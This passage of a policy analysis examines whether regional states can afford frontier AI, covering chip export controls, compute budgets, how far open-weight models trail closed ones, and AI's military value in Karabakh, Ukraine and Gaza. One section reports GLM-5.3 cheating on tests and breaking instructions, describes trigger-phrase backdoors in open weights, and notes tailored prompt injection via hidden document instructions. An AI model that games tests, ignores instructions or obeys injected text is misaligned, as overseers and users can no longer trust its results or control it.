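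Saudi Arabia could pay for frontier-scale compute and still not get it. In November 2025 Humain said it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips. Hours later the US Commerce Department authorised up to 35,000 each for Humain and the Emirati company G42, according to Hancock. Humain's share is under 6 percent of what it planned to buy and would fill perhaps a tenth of a one-gigawatt site.

The United States uses country groups to decide which exports of advanced chips need a licence. According to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), it was requiring licences mainly for countries that raise security or missile concerns or are under a US arms embargo, unless they also count as close partners. By those groupings, exports to Pakistan and Saudi Arabia need a licence, while exports to India, South Korea and Israel don't. Iran and North Korea are under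 embargo.

The Emirates moved to the partner list in July 2026. Their ministries and armed forces can now receive advanced chips without a licence, but state-owned companies do not automatically get the same access. G42, Abu Dhabi's leading AI company, and a related company, Core42, do have it for now. To keep it without reapplying, they must become American companies by 6 April 2027, which would end G42's legal status as an Emirati company.

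These permissions change faster than anyone can build a large data centre. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a worldwide licensing system for chips, and four months later the Trump administration said it would not enforce the system. A rule of 19 November 2026 formally repealed most of it and added licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The requirement for Singapore came nine months after its state fund led Anthropic's funding round. Buyers with an American parent company are exempt.

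The United States also allows AI chip sales to rivals, not just friends. It approved sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China within six months, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026). A committee report singled out four Chinese companies, all of which are on the Pentagon's list of firms with alleged military backing.

Not every developer can avoid the controls by renting compute. The November rule also requires a licence for chips going to any data centre in the world that provides significant compute to companies from embargoed countries, which include China, Iran and North Korea. The threshold is equivalent to about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, an older model that analysts use as a unit. OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million at the end of 2025. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that issued the rule, says it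 aims to stop buyers from evading the restrictions through data centres in third countries. An Israeli or Indian developer can still rent, but mostly from American companies. Five of them owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI.

Pakistan might turn to China, its main arms supplier, but China is short of chips itself. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Epoch AI's median estimate is that Chinese buyers had obtained the equivalent of about 660,000 H100s through smuggling by the end of 2025, with a plausible range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Iran would need a smuggling network of similar size to get near the frontier, and it would have far less money to pay for one.

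People can easily mistake announcements of huge data centres in the region for national capacity. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future in AI, lists plans for 5 gigawatts in the Emirates, 5 in India, 4 in South Korea and 3.5 in Saudi Arabia. Even if companies built all of this by 2031, the total would be under 5 percent of the 370 gigawatts the forecast projects worldwide.

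Much of the hardware would also belong to foreigners or serve them. One of the largest Saudi projects is a 500-megawatt site that Elon Musk announced with Humain. The host government can tax and inspect such a site. In a crisis it might seize the building, but the machines would still need American software and spare parts, and a developer that expected the seizure could delete its weights first.

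The forecast makes a reasonable case that hosting still brings leverage, because foreign companies and governments will hesitate to cut off a state that holds a meaningful share of the world's compute. This leverage helps the state keep its access to others' models more than it helps the state train its own.

### Power and people

Electricity is a lesser obstacle at this scale. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* puts thirty gigawatts at about a quarter of Japan's generating capacity, half of France's and 90 percent of Britain's, but adds that such countries can still build a few gigawatt-scale sites. A state that wanted one frontier developer rather than a whole industry would not need thirty gigawatts now, though it might within a few years if the leaders' compute keeps growing as it has.

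Researchers cost far less than chips. Junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, roughly twice what DeepSeek pays after adjusting for living costs, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). A government could hire 500 people at the American rate for $175 million a year, less than half a percent of the cost of a gigawatt data center. The most sought-after researchers cost far more, and they probably care about more than pay. They also want to test ideas at scale, which takes compute, so a state without chips will struggle to keep its best researchers whatever it pays.

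### How fast the bar is rising

Anthropic's compute spending grows about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. The record capacity of a single data centre has doubled every seven months, more than tripling each year, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Even if India doubled its AI budget every year, the ratio of Anthropic's compute spending to that budget would still double annually.

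Growth this fast has to slow at some point. Capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute*. The five largest American builders of data centres were on course to spend more than their operations bring in by the third quarter of 2026. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, more slowly than in 2023. Europe 2031 forecasts that growth in the world's AI compute will fall from around 2.2 times a year now to 1.25 times by 2031, mainly because there are too few of the one kind of machine that can print the most advanced chips.

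So the fourth premise is true today but may not be true in 2031. A patient state could narrow the gap once the leaders' spending grew more slowly, though the level it would have to match would be much higher than today's.

### The Chinese exception and learning from released models

China is a surprisingly poor fit for the claim that only it and the United States can afford frontier training. On Epoch AI's capability index, every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months. Chinese companies owned a little over 5 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

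Only American companies qualify as frontier developers if the frontier means the very front. If being half a year behind also counts, training costs far less than tens of billions of dollars, and cost excludes fewer states than supporters of the cost argument think. But China has advantages that India and Israel lack, including its own chip industry, a huge home market and many competing developers. These help explain why Chinese firms get so much from modest budgets, and a regional state could not count on the same return.

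Part of the explanation is that followers learn from leaders through distillation, which means training their own models on the answers of stronger ones. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with its Claude models for this purpose.

*Keeping up with the GPTs* examines how much such borrowing saves. Olmo 3, an open model whose training included distillation, beat the best open models of its size using about a sixth as much training data. When DeepSeek distilled its R1 model into smaller ones, a version with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6 percent on a hard mathematics test, compared with 79.8 percent for R1, and a version with 1.5 billion scored 28.9 percent.

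Epoch AI judges that distillation makes a tenfold compute disadvantage several times smaller but probably doesn't remove it. Copying the leaders' methods helps less, because the leaders can copy back and a follower needs months to run its own training. A leading developer can also limit distillation by keeping its best model to itself or choosing its customers. India's disadvantage is much more than tenfold. The IndiaAI Mission's budget averages about $240 million a year, roughly an eightieth of what Anthropic appears to spend on research. Even if distillation made that money go five times as far, it would be equivalent to only about a sixteenth of Anthropic's spending.

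Compute savings are much larger for a narrow skill. On one mathematics benchmark, distillation cut the compute needed by a factor of a hundred or more. An army that wants a model to do one job well may therefore be able to afford one long before it could afford a general frontier model.

### How long a smaller budget takes to catch up

Training also gets cheaper for everyone as methods and data improve. Suppose that reaching a certain capability costs C today, and that the cost falls by a factor of f each year. After t years it is C divided by f to the power t. A state with a budget of B can afford it once the cost has fallen to B, which happens when f to the power t equals C/B. Taking logarithms of both sides gives the waiting time:

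t = ln(C/B) / ln f

If the cost of a capability falls threefold a year, a state with $500 million would have to wait about 2.7 years (ln 20 / ln 3) to afford one that costs $10 billion now. That budget is more than MiniMax and Z.ai together spent on research compute in a year.

A factor of three is in line with several established estimates. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three of them, all at about three to four times a year, though its author doubts that they measure what people think they measure. Newer estimates are higher. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess that the training compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true factor is between 2 and 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) measures the followers' progress directly and estimates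 a factor of 20.

| Yearly fall in cost (f) | Where the value comes from | Years to catch up |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Low end of both newer ranges | 4.3 |
| 3 | Illustration above | 2.7 |
| 10 | Best guess of Epoch AI | 1.3 |
| 20 | Expectation of MIRI | 1.0 |
| 50 | High end of the Epoch AI range | 0.8 |

MIRI took each score on a standard index, found the models that had successively reached it with the least training compute, and fitted a line through them over time. The estimated yearly fall in compute ranged from about twofold to about 30,000-fold depending on the score, and so wide a range gives little confidence in the results. In the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a critic argued that two unusually inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, were driving the result. When the author reran the analysis without them, the weighted average fell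 from about 57 to 44 and the median stayed at 16, and the critic withdrew that objection. The critic also forecast a fall of about thirteenfold over the following year, which the author thought quite likely too. A factor of around 10 is therefore sensible for now, and gives a wait of about sixteen months.

The calculation could be too optimistic for a small budget. The estimates count the compute for training but not failed experiments, and some improvements work much better at large scale. In one comparison, a modern design was 6 times as efficient as an older one in a tiny training run and 26 times as efficient in a run 30 times larger. But falling chip prices, which f also leaves out, would help the state.

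However long the wait, the state will have reached the capability that was at the frontier when it started, but the leaders will have advanced further. If the leaders' spending grows by a factor of g each year and the state's by a factor of b, then after t years the leaders will outspend the state by a factor of (C/B) × (g/b)^t. Cheaper training does not affect this ratio because the leaders benefit from it too and put the savings into better models. If C/B is 20, the leaders triple their spending every year and the state's budget stays flat, the ratio will grow to more than 80 in those sixteen months.

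A state that tripled its budget every year would still spend only a twentieth as much as the leaders, but its lag behind them would stay constant. Because its budget would rise while the cost of each capability fell, the lag would be only ln 20 / ln (10 × 3) years, or about ten and a half months. If it spent a tenth as much as the leaders, the lag would be about eight months. Chinese models have trailed by a similar amount, seven months on average, though the inputs are so uncertain that the match is partly luck.

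To catch up, the state has to increase its spending faster than the leaders do for years. If growth in the leaders' spending slowed to 1.25 times a year and the state doubled its own every year from $500 million, it would catch up after about six and a half years. It would then be spending around $41 billion a year, about what Anthropic spends now.

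## What open-weight models provide and how far they trail the frontier

A state that can't train a frontier model can download an open-weight model that someone else has trained. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, lists the advantages in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Users can adapt an open-weight model, its developer can't withdraw it, and it can run privately, without sending data back to the developer. An army could use one on its own computers to analyze secret intelligence reports.

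The best closed models have consistently been better than open-weight ones. If they are only a few months ahead, it is hard to see why India or South Korea should spend billions on its own frontier model.

### How to measure a lag in months

Analysts measure an open-weight model's lag as the time between the release of the first closed model that scored at least as high and the day the open model's weights became public. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) applies this method to Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337 on an index from Artificial Analysis. Its weights came out on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level. No better open-weight model had come out by 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days. An estimate made just after a big open release will therefore show a shorter lag than one made a month later.

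The score itself can be a simple average of test results, but then somebody has to decide how much each test counts. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, instead borrows a method from school examinations called item response theory. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. Analysts then use a computer to find the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, which lets them compare models that took different tests. Epoch AI's capability index works in much the same way.

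On CAISI's scale, each 400-point increase multiplies a model's odds of success by ten. CAISI scored OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model released at about the same time, at 800. The 460-point difference means GPT-5.5's odds of success are about 14 times as high. On a task that GPT-5.5 solves half the time, DeepSeek V4 Pro should succeed about 7 percent of the time, so a gap of some months can be very noticeable on hard tasks.

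Converting points into months can mislead. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed by an average of eight points, or four months, since January. But Epoch AI also estimates that the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that pace eight points take nearly seven months. The two lags are compatible because the frontier rises in jumps. A new closed model can widen the gap by several points when it is released, but it doesn't change the date on which an older one first reached the open model's score. The scores are also imprecise. Epoch AI's interval for Kimi K2.6, one of the best open models that spring, runs from 148 to 159 points, which is wider than the average gap.

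All of these estimates measure past lags. A general who wants to know when a free copy of today's best model will be available needs a forecast, and forecast lags tend to be longer. In July 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), put Kimi K3 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on Epoch AI's index. The same analyst expected a Chinese model to match Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview 6.6 to 12.5 months after its April 2026 release, most likely after eight or nine.

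### Why the estimates differ

CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro trails the frontier by about eight months, twice the average lag that Epoch AI published for open models in the same month. The estimates differ partly because CAISI measured one model, while Epoch AI averaged over the best open models of the period. The choice of tests probably matters more. DeepSeek's own results put the same model level with American models released only two months earlier.

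CAISI fixed its list of tests in advance and included some that developers can't download. On one of these, which asks a model to rewrite software in another programming language, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent. The two were within three points on three mathematics competitions, but nearly every recent model scores above 90 percent on those, so they can't distinguish the best models from the others.

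CAISI has an interest in the outcome. NIST, the standards agency it belongs to, describes it as part of an effort to "secure and advance American leadership in AI". But other private tests support the same conclusion. In spring 2026, open models were about eight to ten months behind on eight private benchmarks, compared with four to six months on nine public ones. Developers may train models on public test questions, deliberately or by accident.

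Badly configured hosting could be an innocent explanation for some of the difference. People who run private tests often use an outside company to host Chinese models so that the developer never sees the questions, and a configuration error can make a model perform worse. Hosting errors can't easily explain CAISI's result, because CAISI ran the weights itself on rented chips and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores.

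The lag also depends on the subject. In July 2026 AISI found that open models were four to seven months behind in cyber capability, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, on which Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as models released four months before it. The seven-month figure comes from simulated networks, including a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far there as a model nearly seven months older. AISI treats the networks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. They also have no defenders.

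Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind the frontier in cyber capabilities in October, according to Barry's analysis for Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) put the gap slightly smaller in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, where they compare the model's ability to build complete cyberattacks with what Claude Mythos Preview had first shown five months earlier. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Moonshot's model, whose weights came out in November, matched a closed model from June on three new simulated networks. AISI concludes that the gap has stayed about the same.

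Open models trail the frontier by more than the general indices suggest in visual and spatial reasoning, as well as in cyber. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts them about seven months behind on a test of working out from photographs how to assemble furniture.

How far a model appears to trail the frontier depends on the test. On the Artificial Analysis index, which heavily weights coding and short agent tasks, scaling01 found Kimi K3 only about a month and a half behind. But the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack, while the best American models completed 28.5. It also failed all 41 attempts to take full control of a program through a known flaw, while the best models succeeded on about 20.

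| Measured by | Date (2026) | What was compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | May | Best open models since January, general index | 4 months |
| CAISI | May | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five fields | 8 months |
| AISI | July | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, cyber | 4–7 months |
| scaling01 | July | Kimi K3, general index | 4.4–5.3 months |
| Barry | October | GLM-5.3, cyber | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | December | Kimi K3.1 Pro, general index | 3 months |

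A regional state planning around open-weight models should probably assume that they trail the frontier by about half a year for general work and somewhat more for tasks unlike public tests, which include most military tasks.

These comparisons leave out closed models that developers have not released. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, note that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. They also assume that Anthropic finished Mythos in mid-February 2026, 114 days before it released the related Fable model to the public. Adding a 114-day delay to Raschka's 93 days would put Kimi K3.1 Pro nearly seven months behind what the leading developers have internally. That gap matters to a state that worries about what Washington might do with an unreleased model, but much less to Pakistan if India can only rent models that are on the market.

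Forecasts that the lag will soon vanish have been inaccurate. In June 2026 Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, extended the trend on one Artificial Analysis index and found that the lag would reach zero around 3 December. On that day, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days on a related index. Dborin had doubted the forecast because the average lag across 18 separate tests had stayed at just under five months.

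Cloutier and colleagues think the gap moves in cycles. A closed developer finds a new kind of model and jumps ahead, and then the others work out how it did so. By their count, open models needed 8.5 months to catch up with the first reasoning models and between 4.8 and 6 months with the first good agents. They describe the time as halving with each cycle, which slightly overstates the drop in their own numbers, and three cycles are too few to extrapolate from.

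### What it takes to run one

A model's parameters have to fit in the memory of the chips that run it. If each of Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters takes up four bits, or half a byte, together they take up 1.4 terabytes. If each AI chip has 192 gigabytes of memory, the model needs eight chips to hold its parameters, which is the number in a typical AI server.

That leaves about 136 gigabytes of working memory for the text the model is reading and writing. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the newer model can handle a million tokens at once, and a few jobs of that length could use up the spare memory. Anyone serving a busy headquarters would want more than eight chips.

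| Model | Parameters | Size at four bits each | Enough to hold the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | 8 accelerators of 192 GB |
| Amazon Ergo | 1.1 trillion | 550 GB | 3 accelerators |
| A.X K2 | 688 billion | 344 GB | 2 accelerators |
| A small model | 27 billion | 13.5 GB | 1 consumer graphics card |

Storing a parameter in fewer bits means rounding it, which can make the model worse. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) still reproduced the developer's scores on two tests with the model running at eight bits. Four bits means coarser rounding, but at eight bits Kimi K3 would need 15 accelerators.

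Either number is small compared with the cost of training. At $3 per chip-hour, the top of the range that Denain and Wu used for training costs, an eight-chip server costs about $210,000 a year to rent. Newer chips cost more, but even at three times the price, Pakistan could easily afford dozens of such servers. An embargo is also little obstacle at this scale. Nvidia's H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 18 of them would hold Kimi K3's weights. That is a tiny fraction of the number of chips that smugglers have brought into China.

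Open-weight models are also cheap to run. AISI estimated that one attempt at a simulated cyberattack using 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. At the developers' advertised prices, the same attempt would cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

The 27-billion-parameter model in the table is the same size as one in Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 range and slightly larger than India's EKA-1. It would fit on a good gaming graphics card and could run in a vehicle or a forward headquarters without a network connection. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for consumer cards match frontier performance within a year. If that still holds, a model running on one card can now roughly match the best models of late 2025, at least on tests.

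Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) indicates how much ability is lost by using less hardware. In September 2026, the best open model of any size scored only three points below the closed model that led the Artificial Analysis index. The best model for a single server scored ten points below the leader, and the best for a single chip scored 23 points below.

Two sides with equal access to a model's weights would still be unequal if one could run many more copies. An army may want thousands of agents working at once, searching for software flaws or sorting intercepted messages. If all 38,000 chips in India's national facility had 192 gigabytes of memory each, they could hold at most 4,750 copies of Kimi K3, leaving no room for other work. One copy can serve several users, but each then gets slower answers or a smaller share of the memory. As scaling01 points out, in an all-out war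 a side with a million new chips could run far more copies, at higher speed, than a side with older ones.

Open models also need people to maintain them. In Mozilla's survey of developers, open models reached everyday use 12 percentage points less often than closed ones, a gap Mozilla attributes more to tools than to the models' ability. In South Asia, 31 percent of respondents complained of a lack of specialised support, compared with 22 percent overall. The respondents were mostly civilian developers, and an army with secret networks may find it even harder to bring in outside help.

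### Who publishes the weights, and whether to trust them

Most of the strongest open models are Chinese. In August 2026, eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models, had open weights, and seven of those eight came from China. The best American open model in Raschka's comparison, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed frontier, almost twice as far behind as China's Kimi K3.1 Pro. A government that refuses Chinese models for security reasons would therefore be about three months further behind. India, which has fought China on their shared border, might well refuse them, while Pakistan, which buys fighter jets from China, probably wouldn't.

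Developers can also stop publishing weights, and if they all did, the lag would grow by a month every month. Besides Meta's Muse Spark, one example is Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus, which Epoch AI lists as available only through Alibaba's own service, although other Qwen models are open.

A developer that does publish may delay the release or weaken the model first. Z.ai first gave GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that Moonshot removed hacking data before releasing the model's weights. Neither step achieved much, since GLM-5.3's weights were public by September and the weakened Kimi model still matched Claude Mythos 5 in AISI's tests. But developers could withhold much more if their governments told them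 to, and they would probably start with the abilities that armies want most.

Licences are a weaker barrier. Some open weights come with restrictions on use, and Meta's terms for Llama have barred military use, with exceptions for the United States and some of its allies. The threat of a lawsuit is unlikely to deter an army at war. But contractors build many of the applications, and one that sells to both the Indian army and American banks has more to lose.

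It is harder to know whether the weights are safe to use. None of the 16 notable open releases that Mozilla examined came with a full account of its training data. In principle, a developer could train a model to behave normally until its input contains a particular phrase or place name, and then to write faulty code or misread an image. Testers can't try every input, so they could easily miss the trigger. There is no well-documented case of this in a leading open-weight model, but an army choosing software for its air defences may want stronger assurance.

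Accidental faults are better documented. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security company Irregular caught GLM-5.3 cheating on tests and breaking its instructions. Models can also be hijacked when they obey instructions that someone has hidden in an email or document. In CAISI's tests, none of 31 publicly known attacks worked on GLM-5.2, but attacks tailored to the model did, and they needed fewer attempts than against American closed models.

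This is a serious problem for a system that reads captured documents, because the enemy may have written them. The enemy can also download the same weights and test attacks on them in private until one works. Fine-tuning changes the model somewhat, so those attacks might not carry over perfectly.

### Whether a short lag makes frontier training unnecessary

Matching a leading developer's research costs perhaps $20 billion to $25 billion a year and would give a state models some three to ten months ahead of those it could download for free. A smaller programme could easily produce models worse than the free ones. If the state steadily spent a twentieth of what the leaders spend, it would trail them by the ten and a half months estimated earlier, and its own model would be worse than Kimi K3.1 Pro by most measures.

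Regional rivals also care more about each other than about the frontier. If India and Pakistan both run the same Chinese model, neither is behind the other, however far ahead the Americans are. If India rents a closed American model and Pakistan downloads a Chinese one, India's lead is roughly the lag measured above. Military tests of open-weight models help show how much that lead matters in battle, but for many jobs it makes no difference. If a model translates radio intercepts reliably, for example, it remains just as useful for that job when a rival has a better one.

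The lead matters for tasks that only the newer model can do. METR, a research organisation, measures models by the length of task, in human working time, that they complete half the time. Using METR's data, Mozilla estimates that closed models handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open ones do. Both can do jobs of under eight hours and neither can do jobs of more than twelve, so the advantage lies in between. If the lag is L months and the task length doubles every D months, the ratio is

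2^(L/D)

Mozilla's figures of a 4.4-month lag and a 5.5-month doubling time put frontier models ahead of open-weight models by a factor of 1.74. With scaling01's four-month doubling time for software work, the same lag gives a factor of about 2.1. If the doubling time fell to one month, the factor would be about 21, and a model four months behind could be unable to do most of what a rival's model can.

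This is the best reason to doubt that a short lag will stay harmless, but it assumes that the lag stays the same while progress speeds up. If open developers sped up just as much, the lag L would shrink along with D and their ratio would not change. The gap would widen if the leading companies kept their best models to themselves and used them to build the next ones, because followers would have nothing to copy.

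A lag of a few months could matter soonest in cyber conflict, because an attacker needs to find only one flaw that the defender has missed. AISI regards the lag as time for defenders with the best closed models to fix weaknesses before anyone can download a model able to exploit them. Open models can already exploit delays in patching. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks, at about $1,000 each, before users received the updates.

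A state that can't wait months for open-weight models to catch up can usually subscribe to a closed frontier model for a tiny fraction of what training one would cost. Training its own makes sense only if the state needs that lead, can pay for it, and expects its supplier to withdraw access at a critical moment. Israel and South Korea might one day fear losing access enough to try, but both would still depend on American chips.

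## How much battlefield value comes from purchased and open-weight AI

A lead of a few months in general-purpose AI models matters to India or Israel only if it changes what happens in a war. A common view is that it seldom does, because regional forces can get most of AI's battlefield value from imported weapons and downloaded models. Battlefield value here means the improvement in military results that a force gains from an AI system, given its weapons, data and training. The claim is hard to check because measuring that improvement directly would require fighting the same battle again without the AI.

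It helps to break a strike into steps. The attacker has to find the target, identify it correctly, get a weapon to it and destroy it:

P(success) = P(find) × P(identify) × P(reach) × P(destroy)

According to 2024 Pentagon data reported by Air Force Times, the American targeting system Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, and under 30 percent of the time in bad weather or poor visibility. Human analysts were correct 84 percent of the time. If those figures still held, a perfect model would raise identification from 60 to 100 percent and multiply successful strikes by at most 1.67. An army that loses four in five drones to jamming could multiply its successful strikes by up to five if it got them all through. Identification and getting past jamming aren't really independent, but these estimates show why the same software can be worth a lot to one army and little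 to another.

### Five tasks and the models they need

| Task | Usual kind of model | Would a better general model change results? |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance and recognition aboard drones | Vision model with millions of parameters, on the drone | Hardly |
| Combining intelligence and proposing targets | Several specialised models, plus a language model for documents | Somewhat, where the evidence is in text |
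| Translation and staff work | Language model with a few billion to tens of billions of parameters | Little, once the work is reliable |
| Planning | Large language model | Probably, in difficult situations |
| Cyber operations | The most capable model available | Often |

A drone that recognises its own targets needs only a tiny model. YOLO, a widely used family of downloadable vision models, has versions with about three million to 70 million parameters. Kimi K3 has some 40,000 times as many parameters as the largest of them. A frontier model might still help engineers write the drone's code or label its training pictures.

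Several regional forces already have weapons of this kind. A United Nations panel reported in 2021 that Turkish Kargu-2 drones in Libya could attack without a link to an operator, although it did not establish that one had killed anybody that way. Iran's Shahed-136 normally uses satellite navigation, not AI, to reach coordinates its crew enters before launch. Ukrainian officers say they have found an Nvidia Jetson, a small commercial computer for running AI models, in a newer Russian version.

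Systems that combine intelligence use many models. Some pick out vehicles in satellite images, others track radar signals, and a language model may summarise written reports. A better general model helps with the reports, but it can't make up for a satellite that passes over only twice a day. Most regional states also depend on others for at least some of their satellite images.

Translation and staff work need frontier AI least. OpenAI's open-weight Whisper model, which transcribes and translates speech, has about 1.5 billion parameters. *Generative AI and Military Applications*, from the Indian defence research institute IDSA, reports that the Indian Navy is experimenting with Samvaad.ai, a chatbot that retrieves information from large collections of data. For this kind of work, local data can matter more than model size. The Guardian reported in 2025 that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence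 unit, had trained a language model on about 100 billion words of Arabic, much of it from intercepted conversations. The unit reportedly did so partly because commercial models handled spoken dialects poorly, and no foreign developer could have supplied that training data.

Planning means proposing what each unit should do, in what order and with which weapons. Mistakes have serious consequences and each problem is different, so a model can't rely on a memorised manual. IDSA describes an American experiment called Hermes, in which a company adapted a language model to help staff officers plan for a whole region. It also describes a Chinese "virtual AI commander" that judges officers' plans in exercises. Both are exercises, and there is little public evidence about how language models plan in combat.

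In cyber operations, the half-year lag of open-weight models can determine whether an attack works. But the attacker still needs a way into the enemy's network and some knowledge of what is on it, which usually comes from older intelligence work.

### Karabakh and the four days in May

In 2020 Azerbaijan fought Armenia for 44 days over Nagorno-Karabakh and won. It used Turkish Bayraktar TB2 drones and Israeli Harops, which circle over an area and then dive onto a target. By the end of the war, Oryx, a group that counts losses from photographs, had confirmed the loss of 185 Armenian T-72 tanks and 22 Azerbaijani tanks. The side with more drones overhead can record more of the losses it inflicts, so the real ratio was probably less lopsided.

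AI played a small part in the 2020 Nagorno-Karabakh war, though commentators often cite the war as an early success for military AI. A TB2 drone's crew flies it from the ground and marks the target with a laser for the missile. A Harop can home in on a radar without an operator by following the radar's signal, a technique decades older than modern machine learning. Azerbaijan also spent roughly three times as much as Armenia on its forces and had Turkish advisers. It flew old biplanes without pilots to draw fire from Armenian air defences and reveal their positions. Infantry then took the decisive town of Shusha.

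The case supports half of the claim. A regional state with almost no aircraft industry changed the military balance with its neighbour by importing drones. This is evidence about purchased weapons, but it provides hardly any evidence about purchased AI.

Missile range, radar and data links explain well, without any AI, how Pakistan shot down Indian aircraft during the two countries' four-day conflict in May 2025. Pakistan said it had shot down five aircraft, and later six. India admitted losses without giving a number, and American officials told Reuters that Chinese-made J-10 fighters had brought down at least two. Reuters later reported that Indian pilots thought they were out of range because Indian intelligence had underestimated the Chinese PL-15 missile, and that Pakistan had linked its fighters to radar planes and ground sensors.

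Both sides also used imported drones in large numbers. India said Pakistan had sent 300 to 400 drones to 36 places in one night, and that early examination of the wreckage suggested they were a Turkish model. Pakistan claimed to have shot down 77 Indian drones, including Israeli-made Harops. Neither side has shown that its drones did much damage compared with its missiles.

Only India has given a detailed public account of using AI in the May 2025 fighting with Pakistan. Lieutenant General Rajiv Kumar Sahni said in October 2025 that the army had used 23 AI applications, including one that sorts intercepted electronic signals, and claimed 94 percent accuracy. That figure means little without the number of false alarms, and the army that reported it also built the software. Pakistan's air force opened an AI centre in 2020, but no comparable account exists of what the centre contributed to the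 fighting. The applications Sahni described are mostly specialised tools for signals, weather and maps, for which a frontier language model would be an odd choice.

### Jamming in Ukraine

Ukraine offers better evidence that AI itself can change results. Bondar (2025), in a report for the Washington think tank CSIS, estimates that small attack drones hit their targets 10 to 20 percent of the time under manual control and 70 to 80 percent of the time when software takes over the last stretch of the flight. At the midpoints of those ranges, an army needs an average of 1.3 drones per hit instead of nearly seven. Software that costs little per drone can therefore increase hits as much as producing five times as many drones would.

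The comparison has limits. Both percentages are rough estimates because soldiers in combat do not run controlled trials. Pilots may also save the better drones for easier targets. The improvement comes after a person has found and chosen the target, and software that searches for targets unaided does much worse. Matviyuk, a Ukrainian drone developer, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting catches fewer than half of targets because the rest are camouflaged.

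Both armies also fly drones that trail a fibre-optic cable back to the pilot. Jamming doesn't affect the cable, so these drones get much of the same benefit without AI, though their range is limited and the cable can snag. They are the right baseline for AI guidance, which adds less over them than Bondar's figures suggest.

All of this requires cheap chips, pictures of Russian vehicles taken from a drone's point of view, and engineers who can send out an update within days when the enemy changes its camouflage, but it doesn't require a frontier model. Bego concludes more broadly that success depends on a country's commercial technology industry as well as its arms factories. That would favour South Korea, Israel, Turkey and India over Iran and Pakistan, whatever models they can download.

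### Israel's targeting software

Israel has used AI to propose targets on a larger scale than any other regional state. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the armed forces, said in 2023 that Israel used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza and that one system had produced 100 in a day, half of which its forces attacked. He was comparing an ordinary year with a day of war, which exaggerates the software's contribution, but the increase was clearly very large.

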